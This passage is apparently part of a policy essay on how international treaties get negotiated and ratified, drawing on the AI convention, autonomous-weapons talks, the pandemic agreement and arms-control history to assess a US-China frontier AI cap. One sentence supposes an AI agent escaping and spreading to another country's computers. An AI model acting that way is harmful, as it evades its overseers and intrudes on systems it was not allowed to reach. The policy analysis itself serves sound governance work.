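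The Council's foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024 after two years of work, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that 16 countries and the EU signed in the first year after the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania signed later, as shown in the Dutch government database Overheid.nl under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026.

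The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that, as of September, only the EU, which isn't a Council member, had ratified it. Even if four more governments ratified it in December, the convention would not take effect until April 2027 because of a three-month waiting period.

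The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarizes, calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments that sign can immediately say they support the first binding treaty on AI, and its loose wording means they don't have to change their laws yet. They also have a reason to delay ratification. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will begin to interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, and governments can't be sure what the conference will expect of them.

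### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's November review conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries also proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

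The text had already lost substance in September, when a group of government experts finished a draft after three years of work. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) relays a Washington Post account that on the last day, in a closed session with the UN cameras off, the United States and Russia made changes faster than small delegations could follow. Each had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a human review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* adds, citing Human Rights Watch, that the draft still recognized human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the laws of war.

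Some of the deleted safeguards resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 policy. In June Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise that policy within 90 days, and it had not published a new version by late September. The American lawyers were presumably making sure an international text didn't lock in rules their government was about to change.

In November Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, but his account is the most detailed one available. The main proposals, in order, were:

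- a binding protocol that states would negotiate by 2028
- a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain
- an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements"
- at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" that states would "negotiate, by consensus"
- by 3:30, an instrument that they would "elaborate, by consensus", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

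Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. A state that agrees to "negotiate" a protocol has accepted that the result should be law, whereas one that agrees to "elaborate" an instrument can still hold out for guidelines.

The other side had a large majority. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The same report describes China as supporting a new protocol, or at least open to one. China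 risked little by taking that position while Russia was certain to block the protocol.

The experts will now work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the instrument should be binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Adopting it as a protocol would again require consensus. The previous review conference, in December 2021, also sent the subject back to the experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported at the time.

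### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021, more than twenty national leaders called for a treaty to help the world handle the next pandemic better than it had handled COVID-19. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate one by May 2024, but they disagreed about its purpose. Poorer countries mainly wanted vaccines and the knowledge to make them. Richer countries wanted fast access to samples of new viruses and more work on preventing outbreaks, which poorer countries feared they would have to pay for.

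The February 2023 draft supported temporary waivers of patents on pandemic products. The European Union, the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which have large drug companies, opposed measures that might force those companies to give up their technology. The final agreement provides for technology transfer only on terms that both sides accept.

Member states adopted the WHO's pandemic agreement in May 2025, a year late, and only by postponing its central bargain. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses, and in return participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines and drugs they made during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. An annex was supposed to set out the details by May 2026, but it is still unfinished. Five years after deciding to negotiate the agreement, governments still can't sign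 it. They must first adopt the annex, and the agreement won't bind any of them until 60 have ratified it.

### What weakened the texts

In Geneva, the consensus rule let any of the 128 parties block a decision. Moving to the UN General Assembly would remove that veto, and 163 states backed a call for negotiations in one of its committees in October. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for moving the issue to another forum. Governments changed forums to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A majority can agree on a stronger text when consensus isn't required, but it can't bind the countries that objected.

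A great power can also weaken a text without having a veto. Council of Europe negotiators softened the rules on companies so that the United States would sign. It signed in September 2024 but has not ratified the treaty, so the concession achieved very little.

The pandemic talks show that disagreement about aims can stall negotiations by itself. WHO members could have adopted a stronger text by a two-thirds vote, and the United States had left the talks four months before the agreement was ready. The remaining governments still couldn't finish the annex because they want different things from it.

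The voting rule would matter least for a cap on frontier AI, since the United States and China would both have to consent under any rule. Unclear aims would be a greater danger. If one government wanted to prevent superintelligence and the other mainly wanted to keep hackers and terrorists from using AI, they could agree on a treaty that promises "appropriate limits" and leaves the numerical cap to an annex.

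### Ratification in the United States

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 are present, 34 can block it. The senators from the 17 smallest states, which have about 7 percent of the population, would be enough. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a convention on the rights of disabled people, which fell short of two thirds.

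The Senate has approved demanding arms treaties when it was involved early. In 1985 it set up a group of senators to follow the nuclear talks in Geneva, and three years later it approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. New START passed more narrowly in 2010, by 71 to 26.

A president who expects to lose a Senate treaty vote can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority. Presidents have often done this for trade deals, and Richard Nixon did it for a 1972 agreement that froze missile numbers. This route would suit an AI cap fairly well, because Congress would probably have to pass a law to bind companies anyway. But Senate opponents can usually force supporters to find 60 votes, and the House can also reject the agreement.

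The president can make some agreements alone, but can't use them to order companies to stop training models unless existing law allows it. The next president can leave such an agreement just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest example of how a signed treaty can fail at ratification. Negotiators worked on it in Geneva from January 1994 until India blocked consensus in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, and President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests and worried that American weapons would become unreliable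 without testing. Senators would probably raise similar objections to an AI cap, arguing that hidden training runs would go undetected and that the United States would lose its lead.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors in the 1990s ratify it, so each has a veto. Eight have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. India is on the list, so bypassing it in Geneva achieved less than it seemed to. The treaty is still not in force after 30 years, although North Korea was the only country that openly tested nuclear weapons between 2000 and 2025. An AI agreement should require ratification only by the countries it can't work without.

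### Ratification in China

China's cabinet, the State Council, reviews a treaty and submits it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. If a majority approves, the president ratifies the treaty. Because the Communist Party's leaders settle important questions beforehand, this stage is unlikely to produce a surprise like the US Senate's vote in 1999.

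China can therefore move quickly when its leaders want to. It signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016 and ratified it that September. But its leaders can also wait indefinitely. China signed the test-ban treaty on the day it opened for signature and has never ratified it, probably because the United States hasn't. In AI talks, Beijing couldn't be sure that an American president would get 67 Senate votes, while Washington would know that Xi Jinping could get the treaty ratified but might wait until the Senate had voted. The two governments could agree to exchange their ratifications on the same day, as Washington and Moscow did with New START.

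### How long treaties take

Deciding when talks began is partly a matter of judgment, so the totals in this table are approximate.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 years |
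| Intermediate-range missiles | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 6½ years |
| START I | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12½ years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 2 years |
| Comprehensive test ban | 1994 | 1996 | Not in force | Nearly 33 years so far |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | 2½ years |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Under 2 years |

The fast negotiations in the table had advantages that a first treaty on frontier AI would lack if it included the United States and China. New START reused much of START I, the Montreal Protocol built on a 1985 convention, and the supporters of the mine ban went ahead without the largest military powers. The table also leaves out talks that never produced a text, so it makes negotiation look faster than it is.

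AI changes quickly by comparison. The evaluation organization METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that this kind of measure doubles about every four months. If that continued through three years of talks, task length would double nine times, a 512-fold increase.

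The rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean roughly 5,000-fold growth in three years. The average since 2019, about seven months, would mean 35-fold growth. After three years, a model that starts with 16-hour tasks would handle tasks that take a person about 14 weeks at the slowest rate, about four years at the four-month rate, and about 40 years at the fastest. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can say with confidence which rate applies now, and the trend may not last.

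Even at the slowest rate, negotiators who chose a capability test at the start would finish with a treaty about models that few people still used. They would do better to settle early who can change the technical limits and how fast. Scher and colleagues' draft goes a long way in this direction. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, so other parties would be bound by changes that only the United States and China had approved. The US Senate would probably insist on voting on major amendments, and other parliaments would have even more reason to object because their governments would have no vote on the council.

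### Framework conventions

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific limits to later protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that such a convention may be the most workable option for AI because separate treaties for each problem would leave gaps. They also warn that it could be ineffective, as many framework conventions have been. They therefore recommend a hybrid that would cover AI broadly but include specific duties, and ways to carry them out, where governments already agree.

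The climate treaties show why the hybrid is better than a plain framework. Governments negotiated the climate framework convention in about 15 months, and the US Senate approved it in October 1992. The Kyoto Protocol set the first binding limits on emissions in 1997 but didn't enter into force until 2005. Clinton never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against a deal of that kind. The framework was easy to ratify because it left out binding limits, and the protocol that added them faced the same two-thirds rule without the framework's momentum.

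An AI convention could include from the start a duty to warn another country when an escaped AI agent reaches its computers. A training cap would have to come later, since the United States and China haven't agreed on one. The hybrid would therefore make the first treaty more useful, but the cap would still need a second negotiation and another Senate vote.

The Pandemic Agreement reverses the usual order by making governments finish the annex before anyone can sign. This stops them from taking credit for the easy part alone, but a dispute over the annex holds up everything else. An AI agreement could instead let reporting duties start while governments argue about the cap.

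### Starting small and applying a treaty early

A small group of countries can sometimes break a deadlock. After nearly five years of talks on nuclear testing, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote the partial test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963. They left out underground tests, which were the main obstacle, and invited other countries to join. More than 100 signed within months, but France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

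A small group's usefulness depends on its members. The three governments that negotiated in 1963 had carried out nearly all the world's nuclear tests. A treaty on autonomous weapons written by Austria, Mexico and Brazil might create a norm that embarrasses other countries, but it wouldn't restrain the main producers. For frontier AI, the equivalent group is the United States and China, so starting small removes only the delay that other countries would cause.

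Governments can also apply a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally for 47 years. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it applied the treaty provisionally for a month so inspectors could start at once.

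A treaty's duties are binding while a country applies it provisionally. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed but never ratified. A Dutch court set the award aside in 2016, but an appeal court reinstated it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last challenge in October 2025. The case gives governments reason to be careful about what they apply early. A country can normally end provisional application by announcing that it won't join the treaty. An American president couldn't use provisional application to impose a cap on companies without authority from Congress. It would work better for steps that governments can take themselves, such as exchanging lists of their own data centers.

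States can also use the waiting time to prepare for verification, as they have under the test-ban treaty. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996, which has built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, although the treaty isn't in force. An AI commission could develop chip registers and inspection equipment before ratification. But the test-ban commission can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect, and an AI commission would probably face the same restriction.

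### The staged route and its main risk

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical five-stage path to their agreement, which they say is not a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. They would also begin tracking chips and funding research on verification. In the second, they would open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. Negotiations on the training ban and trials of methods for checking chips would begin in the third. The agreement would take effect in the fourth, and countries would use the fifth to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

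Washington and Beijing have announced part of the second stage, the incident channel, but have completed little of the first. The order may not matter much, but the lack of dates is a more serious problem because nothing before the fourth stage limits training. If the first three stages took a year each, the cap would arrive after the same 512-fold growth in task length, assuming a doubling every four months. The trials in the third stage are still worth having, because senators and Chinese officials would both want evidence that inspections work before they accepted a ban.

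Some supporters of a strict treaty object to starting with easy steps. Political will often comes from a scare and then fades. A leader who has signed a declaration can tell voters that the government has dealt with the problem, and the officials who might have negotiated a cap spend the next two years setting up a hotline. Opponents also find shallow agreements, which require little of their members, the easiest to support, and can then cite the first agreement as a reason not to negotiate a second.

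The partial test ban is good evidence for this objection. Radioactive fallout had caused much of the public anger about testing, and the treaty moved American, British and Soviet tests underground, where they caused far less fallout. Pressure for a full ban faded, and the United States carried out about 700 more tests, roughly twice as many as before the treaty. But a full ban wasn't clearly achievable in 1963, since the governments couldn't agree on inspections. The partial ban also protected people from fallout, and that protection was worth having even if it delayed a better treaty.

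The ozone treaties are evidence to the contrary, because the general convention of 1985 led to binding limits in 1987. But governments had already planned further talks on a protocol, and scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the convention opened for signature. That finding increased political will just as the negotiators needed it.

AI may also produce new scares, as it did in July 2026, so an early step doesn't necessarily waste the only opportunity. An early step is most likely to help if it prepares something a later limit needs and sets a date for the next decision. A US-China declaration promising a first exchange of chip counts within six months would meet both conditions. The new mandate on autonomous weapons has a date, 2028, but the experts only have to deliver an instrument and a recommendation about its legal form by then.
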